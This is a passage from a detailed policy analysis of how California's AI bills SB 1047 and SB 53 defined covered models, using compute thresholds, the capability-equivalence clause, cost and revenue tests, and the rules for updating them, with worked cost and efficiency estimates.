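operations. To find when the requirement has fallen to a hundredth of its original size, 10^24 operations, set g^t equal to 100, which gives t = ln 100 / ln g. The answer is about 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year, 2.6 years if it grows sixfold and 1.7 years if it grows sixteenfold.

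Tripling is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared more than 200 test results from models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. A hundredfold fall takes 6.6 halvings, or 4.4 years at the central estimate and 2.8 to 7.8 years across the interval. The paper measured how well models predicted text, which is steadier than the benchmark scores the clause relied on, so a developer applying the clause would have faced an even wider range. Progress in image recognition was slower. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 97.7 percent over seven years, a factor of 1.7 a year, and at that rate a hundredfold fall would take eight and a half years.

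Sixfold is a little above the top of Ho and colleagues' interval, and sixteenfold is far above it. Such rates are more plausible for a company catching up than for one at the frontier. A company catching up can copy published methods, knows that the goal is attainable, and can train on the output of a stronger model, so its cost of reaching an old capability level may fall faster than the leaders' methods improve.

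Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin* (2024), a law firm's guide to the bill, put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $100 million in July 2024. At that price, and with no change in what computing costs, reaching the bar would have required:

| Year | Efficiency grows 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 FLOP, $100 million | 10^26 FLOP, $100 million | 10^26 FLOP, $100 million |
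| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25, $33 million | 1.7 × 10^25, $17 million | 6.3 × 10^24, $6.3 million |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25, $11 million | 2.8 × 10^24, $2.8 million | 3.9 × 10^23, $390,000 |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24, $3.7 million | 4.6 × 10^23, $460,000 | 2.4 × 10^22, $24,000 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24, $1.2 million | 7.7 × 10^22, $77,000 | 1.5 × 10^21, $1,500 |

The formula may be unreliable in the bottom right corner, because a fast rate measured over a year or two may not last for four. The resulting forecast of $1,500 for a model at the 2024 frontier is hard to believe. The dollar figures also cover only the final training run. A company that spends $1.2 million on that run will also have paid for staff, data and failed experiments, so even the lower figures do not mean that a hobbyist could afford to develop such a model.

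Cheaper chips would make the cost of reaching the bar fall faster. If the price of an operation dropped by a quarter each year while efficiency tripled, the cost would fall fourfold a year, from $100 million to $1 million in about 3.3 years. Under the operation count alone, only the price of computing matters, so the same fall would take 16 years. This difference illustrates the supporter's point that nearly all of the spread to small developers would have come from the clause. The shocks that Ball allowed for would not have changed much. With efficiency tripling every year, even a threefold rise in chip prices would have delayed the fall by only one year.

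#### Gains that depend on scale

The formula uses the same g for training runs of every size, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traced much of the measured improvement to changes that help large runs more than small ones, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than researchers had assumed.

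This matters for a fixed bar because each improvement lets the developer reach it with a smaller run, and the next improvement has to work at that smaller size. Suppose the yearly gain is threefold at 10^26 operations but declines smoothly to twofold at 10^24. The compute needed to reach the bar would then take about 5.2 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of the 4.2 years it would take at a constant threefold gain. A steeper decline in the gain would delay it further. A regulator who took g from the largest laboratories would therefore expect small developers to reach the bar sooner than they actually would.

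Reaching the bar does get cheaper over time, but nobody could have reliably predicted how soon. Under the moderate assumptions, a $1 million training run would reach it between about 2027 and 2032. In 2024, a legislator could reasonably have seen 2027 as an emergency and 2032 as a problem for a later Legislature.

### Mowshowitz's first answer: the bar moves with the frontier

When Ball's essay appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the definition clearly applied only to models at the frontier. On his reading, the bar rises with the best models instead of staying at its 2024 level, so a model that only matches last year's performance is not covered, however cheap such models become to train.

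Mowshowitz also doubted that open models were close to the threshold. He wrote that a handful of companies might have to worry in the future "if OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5 for a while", and he named Mistral and Meta rather than any small startup. His answer depended heavily on the threshold moving, since OpenAI could take its rivals out of the definition by releasing a better model.

The March text contradicted Mowshowitz's earlier reading that the definition tracked the current state of the art, and by late April he had changed his account. In the later post, he described the bar as what a state-of-the-art run of 10^26 operations would achieve in 2024, and he asked Wiener to make that plainer and to specify a date within the year. He still told readers that the bill would not matter to most AI developers, but he could no longer base that on the definition alone. He added that a developer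 behind the current state of the art could get an exemption and so would have minimal duties.

### Cheap models can be as dangerous as expensive ones

Mowshowitz gave a stronger defense in the same post, accepting every step of the critics' argument. He granted that by 2027 smaller models might perform at the level people at the time expected of GPT-5, that the clause would start to apply to many more companies, and that perhaps none of them could honestly claim an exemption. He would still have kept the clause, because if nobody could show that models that strong were safe without precautions, the fact that some had taken only 10^25 operations to train "does not change what they can do".

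The Judiciary Committee also said the clause was meant to keep covering models powerful enough to cause critical harm as the right compute threshold changed. That purpose is also the best reply to Chilson. If a small company's model and a large company's model can both help someone attack a power grid, they ought to face the same rules, even if one cost less to develop.

That defense depends on the choice of level, though, and Wiener had chosen 10^26 as a prudent place to start testing, before anyone knew whether models of that size were dangerous. Laboratories would learn more as they trained and tested larger models. If they found that models at the 2024 bar could help make a biological weapon, falling costs would strengthen the case for the clause, since more people could build such a model each year. If they found no such danger, there would be little safety reason to keep regulating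 new models at the same level. *Thoughts on SB 1047* said that the first generation above the threshold would probably not be dangerous, and that hazardous capabilities would arrive later, perhaps much later.

A given capability level can also become more or less dangerous as defenses change. Ball told his correspondent that models able to help with dangerous things would exist regardless, and that governments would do better to police the manufacturing steps a biological weapon requires. *Thoughts on SB 1047* also allowed for changing defenses by treating the limits on releasing a hazardous open model as lasting only until the world could withstand it. The clause had no such provision, so a level that justified precautions in 2024 would still have defined coverage in 2034, even after ten years of better defenses.

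Mowshowitz proposed a fix that would not change the clause. Developers would judge hazardous capabilities against the help already available from safe covered models, instead of against a world without covered models. A developer in 2030 would then be responsible only for what its own model added. This would have solved much of the problem of ordinary models, since a model that added nothing to what earlier models offered could be hazardous only if those models were hazardous too.

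### What the exemption would have left for a small developer to do

The limited duty exemption is consistent with all four steps by which an ordinary model becomes covered, but it would have made coverage matter much less. *Thoughts on SB 1047* expected exemptions to do "a lot of work" and warned against thinking of them as an edge case. Perhaps three organizations at the frontier would have had to show from scratch that their models lacked hazardous capabilities, and every developer behind them could have claimed the exemption by pointing to a stronger exempt model.

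Critics doubted that anyone could make a positive safety determination. Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), a trade group's letter from April, called it "effectively impossible" because the developer had to judge a model before training it. The Judiciary Committee pointed out that a developer could train without one, but thought most developers would be unable to make the determination before training. That seems right for a laboratory building the strongest model in the world, but much less likely for a company building the fiftieth-strongest if a stronger model has already passed. As for testing after training, the blog post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* noted that many models had already passed earlier versions of the tests recommended by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

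On this view, the exemption would have matched the actual danger fairly well, since small developers could rely on it only if models at the 2024 level proved harmless. But their access to it also depended on what the largest laboratories did. The exemption was optional, and a large laboratory that already had strong security might have preferred the bill's precautions to certifying, under penalty of perjury, that its model lacked hazardous capabilities. If all the leading laboratories had chosen the precautions, a small developer would have had no exempt model to cite, however harmless its own model was.

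#### The cost of the certificate

Even an easy exemption required paperwork. Mowshowitz thought its cost was trivial compared with the cost of training, and wrote that a company unable to do the paperwork could not afford to train the model either. This was true in 2024, but it assumes that covered models will stay expensive, which the critics denied. If a forecast of benchmark scores, a lawyer's review and the filing cost $100,000 in total, they would add 0.1% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 10% to the cost of a $1 million run. Mowshowitz saw a related problem with the fees the state could charge, and suggested waiving them for small businesses that asked for exemptions.

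Developers would also have had to sign under penalty of perjury, and Ball wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. That was an exaggeration, at least by March, when the bill included its rule for good-faith errors. Perjury also requires a deliberate falsehood, and Mowshowitz put federal prosecutions for it at 300 to 400 a year, out of more than 80,000 criminal cases. One of his readers found the low number less reassuring, because prosecutors can use a rarely charged crime when they want to go after somebody. Prosecution was unlikely for any developer, but a startup's founder would have had fewer lawyers to consult before signing.

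*Thoughts on SB 1047* also suggested relaxing the condition that a model score lower on every relevant benchmark, because scores are noisy. A small company that missed the advance exemption because of one stray score might have spent more on the full precautions than on a $1 million training run.

### How much is "almost everything"?

The critics were right that the capability threshold was fixed and that reaching it would get cheaper. They had a weaker case when they implied that the bill would eventually cover most of the AI industry. The duties did not apply to derivative models, and Mowshowitz observed that most open models are modified versions of somebody else's. A hospital that adapts a free model to summarize patient notes would have had no duties under these rules in 2024 or in 2034. The same is true of a company that trains a narrow system to read X-rays, which would do badly on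 tests of general performance.

The clause would have covered anyone whose model matched the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If efficiency tripled each year, that would take about 1.4 × 10^23 operations by 2030, or $140,000 of computing at the 2024 price, which many universities and startups could afford. Techdirt gives about 10^23 operations for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A smaller project, limited to 10^22 operations, would reach the 2024 level after 8.4 years if efficiency tripled annually, or 5.1 years if it grew sixfold annually. One reader of Mowshowitz's post guessed that fewer than 20 American companies would be training models with 10^26 operations in 2030, because most would rather license a model than build one. That guess leaves out developers who could match the 2024 level with fewer operations.

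The claim that the clause would come to cover almost everything is therefore fair for one group, the new general-purpose models that companies train from scratch and hope to sell. A company would have little reason to build such a model in 2030 if it were worse than the best of 2024, because customers could choose from dozens of better ones.

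## June to September 2024: a $100 million test replaces the clause

Wiener had not meant to regulate small companies. Before the Senate voted, he wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated May 20, that some people had raised good-faith concerns about burdens on smaller developers and academics, and that he was considering changes to the definition of a covered model. He described the models his bill covered as "today costing over $100 million dollars". The bill did not include that figure, and the critics' argument was that covered models would come to cost less. Two weeks later, he made a cost of over $100 million a requirement for a model to be covered.

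### The June 5 amendment

On June 5, with the bill before the Assembly, an amendment deleted the clause that covered models expected to match a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the California Legislature's amended text, a model was covered only if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations and that much computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer had to reasonably assess this cost using the "average market prices of cloud compute" at the time of training. From January 1, 2026, the dollar figure would rise each year with California's consumer prices.

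Because the test used market prices, a company with its own data center or a large discount could not avoid the bill's requirements by showing that it had paid less. Only the cost of computing power counted toward the $100 million, not salaries, data or office rent.

The new definition was much easier to apply. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^25 operations could tell from that number alone that the model wouldn't be covered, without choosing benchmarks or forecasting a score. A cloud provider could estimate the operations and the cost from what it knew about its machines and prices.

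The drafters missed one reference to the old wording. A developer could still claim the limited duty exemption by showing that its model would score lower than an exempt model on all benchmarks "relevant under" the definition of a covered model. But that definition no longer mentioned benchmarks, so developers had to rely on the Frontier Model Division, which was to issue guidance about the relevant benchmarks by July 2026.

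The same amendment fixed one of the clause's worst effects as the clause itself disappeared. Until June, a developer had to judge whether its model was hazardous by comparing it with a world that had no covered models. The June 5 text changed the comparison to a world with no non-exempt covered models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed this as the fix for one of his main concerns.

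### The reasons Wiener and the sponsors gave

Wiener announced the $100 million test at a town hall before the new text appeared. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. He added that he wanted the bill to be "light touch". Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said the definition was meant for an extraordinarily small number of companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. After the amendment, MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quoted Wiener as saying the bill focused on "well-resourced developers".

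Wiener gave the fullest explanation in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a July 1 letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), two startup investors that opposed the bill. He wrote that his commitment to "avoid unintentionally sweeping in startups" had led to the $100 million requirement, among other amendments. Y Combinator had complained that a count of operations might not capture what future models could do. Wiener answered that the count excluded models already tested and found to lack the ability to cause critical harm, and that the cost test kept the bill focused on "only the largest and most powerful models".

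These reasons are about who would have to comply. Wiener did not explain in the letter what should happen if a company built an equally powerful model for $20 million, the case the clause had addressed.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) gives a reason closer to the critics' argument, that smaller companies would eventually be able to afford 10^26 operations as computing power got cheaper. This is true but understates the change, because the article says the original definition relied only on computing power and so leaves out the clause. The clause would have brought in small companies considerably sooner than falling chip prices would have.

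### What changed when "or" became "and"

Before June, a model was covered if it passed either the operation count or the performance test. The new definition required a model to pass both the operation count and a cost test. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could therefore no longer be covered, however capable it was, and a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 might not be covered either if the computing cost no more than $100 million.

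The drafters could have kept the clause and added the cost test, covering any model that passed either of the old tests and also cost more than $100 million. This would have covered almost the same models. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, every run above the cost floor also exceeds 10^26 operations, so the clause would cover no additional models. To keep the clause useful while protecting startups, Wiener would have needed a much lower floor, perhaps $10 million.

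### What $100 million buys

Suppose a chip rated at 1,000 trillion operations a second runs at 40 percent of that speed during training, and rents for $2 an hour. These are round numbers for illustration. The chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, so the threshold run takes

10^26 / (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

and costs about $139 million. A developer that trains a model slightly above 10^26 operations at this price is covered. If the rental price falls below $1.44 an hour, the same run costs less than $100 million and the model is not covered. The developer would have to train with more operations before the bill applied:

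| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations a covered model must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| $0.25 | $17 million | 5.8 × 10^26 |

A faster chip at the same rent has the same effect as a cheaper one, because both increase the number of operations a dollar buys. Once a dollar buys more than 10^18 operations, the cost floor determines which models are covered, rather than the operation count.

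In 2024, 10^26 operations already cost close to $100 million. Mowshowitz cites rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older chip. Clark expected the next generation of chips to lower the cost further. Heim and Koessler also estimated about $70 million. At that price, a developer had to use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million and be covered on the day the amendment appeared. Mowshowitz expected the cost of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million within the year and concluded that the 10^26 requirement effectively no longer mattered.

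The cost test still left some room for judgment. In Clark's two estimates, a run of exactly the threshold size cost more than the floor at A100 prices and less at the lower figure, and the bill did not specify which chips belonged in the average. It also did not specify how fully to assume the chips were used. If the chip in the example ran at 60 percent of its rated speed instead of 40, the run would take 46 million chip-hours and cost about $93 million. A developer near the floor could reasonably have concluded that its run was above or below it. But these choices change the estimate by a factor of perhaps two, and anyone can look up rental prices, so this is a much smaller problem than deciding whether an untrained model will be "similar" to a hypothetical one.

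Over several years, the cost test moves coverage in the opposite direction from the clause. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million at the start, the price of an operation falls by a quarter each year, and methods become three times as efficient annually. After three years, leaving out inflation:

- The clause would cover a new model trained with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, because that would be enough to match the 2024 level.
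- The June definition would cover a new model only above 2.4 × 10^26 operations, because $100 million would buy that many.

The second figure is 64 times the first. The strongest model outside the June definition would perform as well as one trained with 6.4 × 10^27 operations using 2024 methods. Mowshowitz wrote of this reversal, "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." The inflation adjustment adds slightly to this weakening. At 3 percent inflation, five annual adjustments would raise the floor to about $116 million.

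The bill could still have come to cover more companies if more of them chose to spend over $100 million on a training run. Wiener said he wanted the definition to follow companies' budgets.

### Modified models

The amendments also had to settle when someone who modified a large model became responsible for it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* noted in June that many startups build on openly available models because they cannot afford to make their own. Before the amendments, the bill did not limit how much further training a derivative model could receive, so the original developer might have been responsible for another company's work.

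Under the June 5 text, a model was no longer a derivative if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. A startup needed to know that original figure to apply the rule, so the bill required developers whose models others could fine-tune to give those users enough information to work it out. Mowshowitz had suggested a fix of this kind and called it "The Big Fix".

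The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed replacing the percentage with a fixed number of operations in amendments for a June 18 hearing, and the change entered the bill on June 20. Under the new rule, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and became its developer. This was close to the old limit of 2.5 × 10^25 for an original model trained with 10^26 operations. The old limit for a model trained with 10^27 operations would have been 2.5 × 10^26, so responsibility now passed to the company that fine-tuned it after about an eighth as much computation.

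The Assembly committee doubted that its own threshold was low enough. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). According to OpenAI, its models' behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million. The original developer would have had to guarantee the model's safety after any amount of fine-tuning from that level up to almost a third of the original training run, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

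At the prices in the example above, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million, but the June 20 text had no cost test for fine-tuning. Wiener added one in August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a person who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would have no duties as a developer. He added that a developer would count only its own fine-tuning, since openly available models may have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before release.

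The bill's final text seems to contain a mistake. It used the $10 million figure to define both a new covered model, where the figure protected startups, and a "covered model derivative", a modified copy for which the original developer remained partly responsible. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 was neither, unless it fell into another category, such as copies combined with other software. The drafters probably did not mean to exclude the small modifications that had worried the committee.

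| Version | New models covered | Fine-tuning | Who could change the compute figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Above 10^26 operations, or expected to match a 2024 model above 10^26 | No limit on a derivative | The Legislature |
| June 5 | Above 10^26 and more than $100 million | No longer a derivative above 25% of the original computing | The Legislature |
| June 20 | As on June 5, with prices taken at the start of training | New covered model from 3 × 10^25 | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 |
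| August, as passed | As on June 20 | New covered model from 3 × 10^25 and above $10 million | Government Operations Agency, from 2027, with the Board's approval |

### Who could change the numbers

Under the June 5 text, only the Legislature could change the definition. The Frontier Model Division's guidance was only to help developers tell whether a model was covered. The Assembly committee gave the Division the power to issue binding regulations instead. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Division would set the operation counts for new models and for fine-tuning. If it missed the first deadline, the original figures would stay in force until it acted.

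The committee's first reason was that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm as data and designs improved, which would make the threshold too high. Its second was that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and testing them rigorously would make little sense once other models were using 10^28 or 10^29.

The power the committee wrote could deal with the second case but not the first, because the Division could change the number of operations but not the $100 million floor. At $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have covered such a run. The committee saw part of this problem and wrote that the Legislature might have to change the floor if the cost of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous. The cost had already fallen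 below that amount, according to estimates by Clark and by Heim and Koessler.

Wiener's July letter said the power would let the bill "adapt as we learn more about AI safety and risk". He wrote that the Division could use it "after 2027", and Tech Brew (2024) repeated the phrase, although the committee's text allowed new figures from January 1, 2027. Once the cost floor was the stricter of the two tests, the state could cover fewer models by raising the number of operations required, but lowering it would have had no effect. The capability-equivalence clause, by contrast, would have lowered that number without a new regulation.

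The committee also proposed a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Division, with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community. In August, Wiener dropped the Division after complaints about what Calvin called "excessive institutional overhead". The Division's power over the compute figures went to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department. The Board grew to nine members and had to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect. Inside Global Tech compared the agency's power with the Commerce Department's under Biden's executive order, and noted that the agency could not change the dollar threshold.

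#### The end of the limited duty exemption

The June 20 text also removed the limited duty exemption. The committee thought it made little sense to ask developers to assess a model before it existed, or to exempt some covered models from the whole bill when the bill treated all of them as inherently risky. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks.

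The clause would have been far harder to defend without the exemption, which Mowshowitz and other supporters had relied on to keep the burden on small developers light. If Wiener had kept the clause on June 5 and accepted the committee's amendments two weeks later, a startup that matched the 2024 capability level in 2029 would have owed the same duties as the largest laboratory. With a $100 million floor, the committee could remove the exemption without this effect.

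### What opponents still objected to

The new definition did not win over the bill's main opponents. Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), an August 2 letter to Wiener, called his thresholds "arbitrary and shifting" and said startups would still be covered. It called the $100 million figure largely meaningless because many AI startups had raised more than that to pay for training. But the bill measured spending on the computing for one model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on that. Foley & Lardner told its clients in July that training cost was the key figure to watch.

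The firm also misread the bill when it forecast that coverage would expand quickly. It wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and that the number would probably triple within the year. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The letter's three examples were GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1, which their developers had trained from scratch, and the threshold for such models was 10^26 operations and $100 million. The firm also compared the bill to 1990s export controls that restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. This was a fair warning about any fixed measure of computing power, but the cost floor was a good answer to it, because as computing got cheaper, new models trained with the same amount of it would fall below $100 million.

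Andreessen Horowitz made a better point when it complained that the bill gave the Division "unchecked discretion" over the definition, with no guarantee that it would leave startups alone. The Assembly committee had called this discretion "considerably constrained", because new figures had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, and had to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. But an agency could justify a wide range of numbers under those criteria. The cost floor gave new models more reliable protection, because even if the Division had set the threshold at a single operation, the bill would not have covered a model that cost $1 million to train.

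Fine-tuning had no such floor when the firm wrote its letter, so the Division could have lowered that threshold until it covered startups. The firm's claim that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" was largely correct under the early August text, though Brookings later listed it as a misrepresentation. The firm did overstate the bill's reach by adding that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, because a company that used less than the threshold amount of computing was not a developer under the bill. The $10 million floor came two weeks later, and Calvin stressed that no agency could change it.

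Others objected to more than the thresholds. Democrats on the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives wrote to Newsom against the bill on August 15. In a second letter four days later, they acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

### What supporters thought the bill had lost

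Mowshowitz, who had defended the clause since April, wrote that the word "and" made his heart sink. He agreed that the amendment had one clear benefit, which was that nobody could now honestly claim the bill would cover academics or small businesses. He also hoped it would make little practical difference. He reasoned that the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million, so a company spending less than that in 2026 would be behind somebody else's stronger model and would have qualified for an exemption anyway. The amendment would save that company only some paperwork.

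This works if the stronger model turns out to be safe. But suppose a laboratory spends $200 million in 2025 on a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. The bill requires the laboratory to assess that risk and take precautions. If each year methods become three times as efficient and the price of computing falls by a quarter, a second company can match the model two years later for $12.5 million. The June definition does not cover the second company's model. The earlier version of the bill would have required that company to take precautions too, because the first model had no exemption on which it could base its own.

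The amendment therefore stopped covering the later, cheaper models. Mowshowitz had wanted to keep them covered, arguing that a low training cost did not make a model any safer. The state might have learned what was coming from the first laboratory's tests, but the Government Operations Agency could not have responded by lowering the operation count. The Legislature would have had to pass another law while other companies were already copying the result.

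### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, two days after Brookings had urged him to judge it by its text. In his veto message, he wrote that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on its actual risks. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions.

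Newsom's complaint about cost applies to the bill he received, but not to the one the Senate passed in May. The clause in that version covered models with strong general performance, regardless of how much their developers had spent. Wiener had replaced it with a cost test to reassure startups and their investors. A supporter of the original bill could fairly reply that Newsom was objecting to a gap the Legislature had created that summer.

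This reply does not address the rest of Newsom's message. The clause was based on general performance, so it could have missed a small model that was dangerous only in virology. It also applied equally whether a developer meant its model for a hospital or a video game. If Wiener had kept the clause, Newsom would also have had to weigh the objection that led to its removal, that the bill would eventually cover startups building ordinary models.

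## 2025: SB 53 keeps the compute figure and moves updating to the Legislature

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself." He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley to advise the state. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models released a draft report in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17. The group did not endorse any bill, but Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to carry out its recommendations.

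### What the Working Group thought of thresholds

The Working Group sorted thresholds by what they measure:

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Example from other laws | The group's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Employees or revenue | Firms with at most 10 employees need not keep some injury records | Generally undesirable |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Plants emitting 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | Compute may be the best of these, but not on its own |
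| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, with practical problems |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | EU platforms with 45 million monthly users face more scrutiny | Promising, with practical problems |

Its basic advice was to choose a threshold that fits the law's purpose. A legislature can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue if it wants to protect startups, or have models tested for a dangerous ability if it wants to discourage that use. By that standard, the capability-equivalence clause fitted SB 1047's purpose only loosely, because the clause tested general performance instead of dangerous abilities.

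The group also asked how early a developer can find out whether it is covered, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether an outsider can check the answer. Training compute does well on the first two. The group thought test results were easier to check, because someone else can rerun a test. Heim and Koessler had counted verification as a strength of compute, but outsiders can't rely on a cloud provider's records when the developer owns the data center.

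Timing was a serious problem for the clause in SB 1047 because that bill's duties began before training. It would have mattered less in SB 53, which requires developers to report on each covered model at release, when they have a finished model to test.

The group argued against relying on compute alone, partly because it becomes a less accurate measure as methods improve. Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and images, also use very different amounts of compute. A compute count leaves out how widely people use a model, which affects how much harm it can do. Distillation and AI-generated training data make it hard to decide which operations to count. The group concluded that compute thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look.

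The group criticized thresholds based on developer size more strongly. Small companies can build influential and risky models, and the group cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by number of employees. A size threshold could also cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

The group did not recommend one combination of measures. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which treats 10^25 FLOP as the default sign of a model with systemic risk but lets the regulator also consider benchmarks, users and other evidence. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a dangerous model below that threshold. The group wanted legislatures to provide a way to change both the threshold and the measure it uses, whichever measure they chose.

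That emphasis grew between the draft and the final version. More than 60 people and organizations sent comments. Those who wrote about thresholds broadly agreed that thresholds have to change over time, but disagreed about compute. Some thought a compute threshold was necessary, while others wanted the group to reject it more firmly. The final version has a stronger criticism of using compute alone and new references to algorithmic efficiency and distillation.

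### How a compute threshold goes out of date

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, a set of comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) dealt almost entirely with definitions. They called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and expected that, by default, a law without it would stop covering what its drafters had in mind.

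The law might cover large models that now seem harmless, miss dangerous ones below the compute threshold, or do both, which they called "truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible."

The last case is the worst because changing the threshold can't fix it. Suppose that in 2028 one company trains an ordinary model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and another, with better methods, trains a dangerous one with 3 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 covers the ordinary model and misses the dangerous one. If the state lowers the threshold enough to cover the dangerous model, it still covers the ordinary one, and if it raises the threshold enough to exempt the ordinary model, it still misses the dangerous one. The state would have to measure something other than operations.

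Arnold and Bernardo recommended combining compute with tests of capability, which track risk more closely and need less updating. They would test only models above a compute threshold, whereas SB 1047's early drafts covered any model that met either the compute or the capability criterion. Their approach can exempt large harmless models but still misses capable models below the threshold.

If methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. Setting the filter at 10^25 instead of 10^26 would therefore keep models with the same performance covered for about two years longer.

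The comments also covered why legislators hesitate to let an agency update a law: companies may not be able to plan, the agency may extend the law far beyond its purpose, or it may lack the expertise. Arnold and Bernardo thought a legislature could manage all three risks by stating the purpose and limits of future changes, listing the evidence the agency must consider, setting a schedule for reviews, and giving the job to a competent body with enough staff. They wrongly said that the final SB 1047 had no updating apart from inflation adjustments. A state agency could have changed the bill's compute figures starting in 2027.

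### The large developer in July 2025

The July 8, 2025 version of SB 53 followed much of this advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes that version and the amendments Wiener had agreed to make.

The July 8 text applied to a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model was one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The definition involved no comparison with another model and no benchmark.

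The July 16 amendments added a second condition, that the developer had more than $100 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The committee introduced this as an answer to the Working Group's warning that compute alone was an imperfect basis for coverage. But the group had wanted closer scrutiny of developers that passed the compute filter, and had advised against generic tests of company size. A revenue test can only remove companies from coverage, so it cannot help the state find a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below the compute threshold.

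The committee's other reason, that it wanted to spare smaller startups, fits the amendment better. The committee noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same $100 million figure in a proposed transparency framework.

The number also resembles the $100 million in SB 1047, but that figure applied to the market price of the computing for one model, while the July amendments used a company's revenue. If a new company with no sales raised $2 billion from investors and spent $300 million of it on a training run above 10^26 operations, SB 1047 would have covered the model, but the July amendments would have left the company out of SB 53. If a company with $150 million in revenue trained a model just above 10^26 operations for $70 million, SB 53 as amended in July would have covered the company, but SB 1047 would not have covered the model.

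The drafters first relied on the operation count to limit the bill to well-funded developers, then used the revenue condition instead. The July 8 text included a finding that 10^26 operations captured "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on foundation models. The amendments removed this finding, which would have become less accurate as computing got cheaper. A revenue condition keeps out small companies whatever a training run costs.

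#### What the Attorney General could have changed

Under the July text, the Attorney General could issue regulations updating the definition of a large developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The bill used the word "may", though the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection at one point called this a requirement. If the Attorney General did nothing, the original definition stayed in force.

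The committee expected that new regulations under this power might use model capabilities or financial resources in place of compute. A performance test could therefore have returned to California law without another vote of the Legislature.

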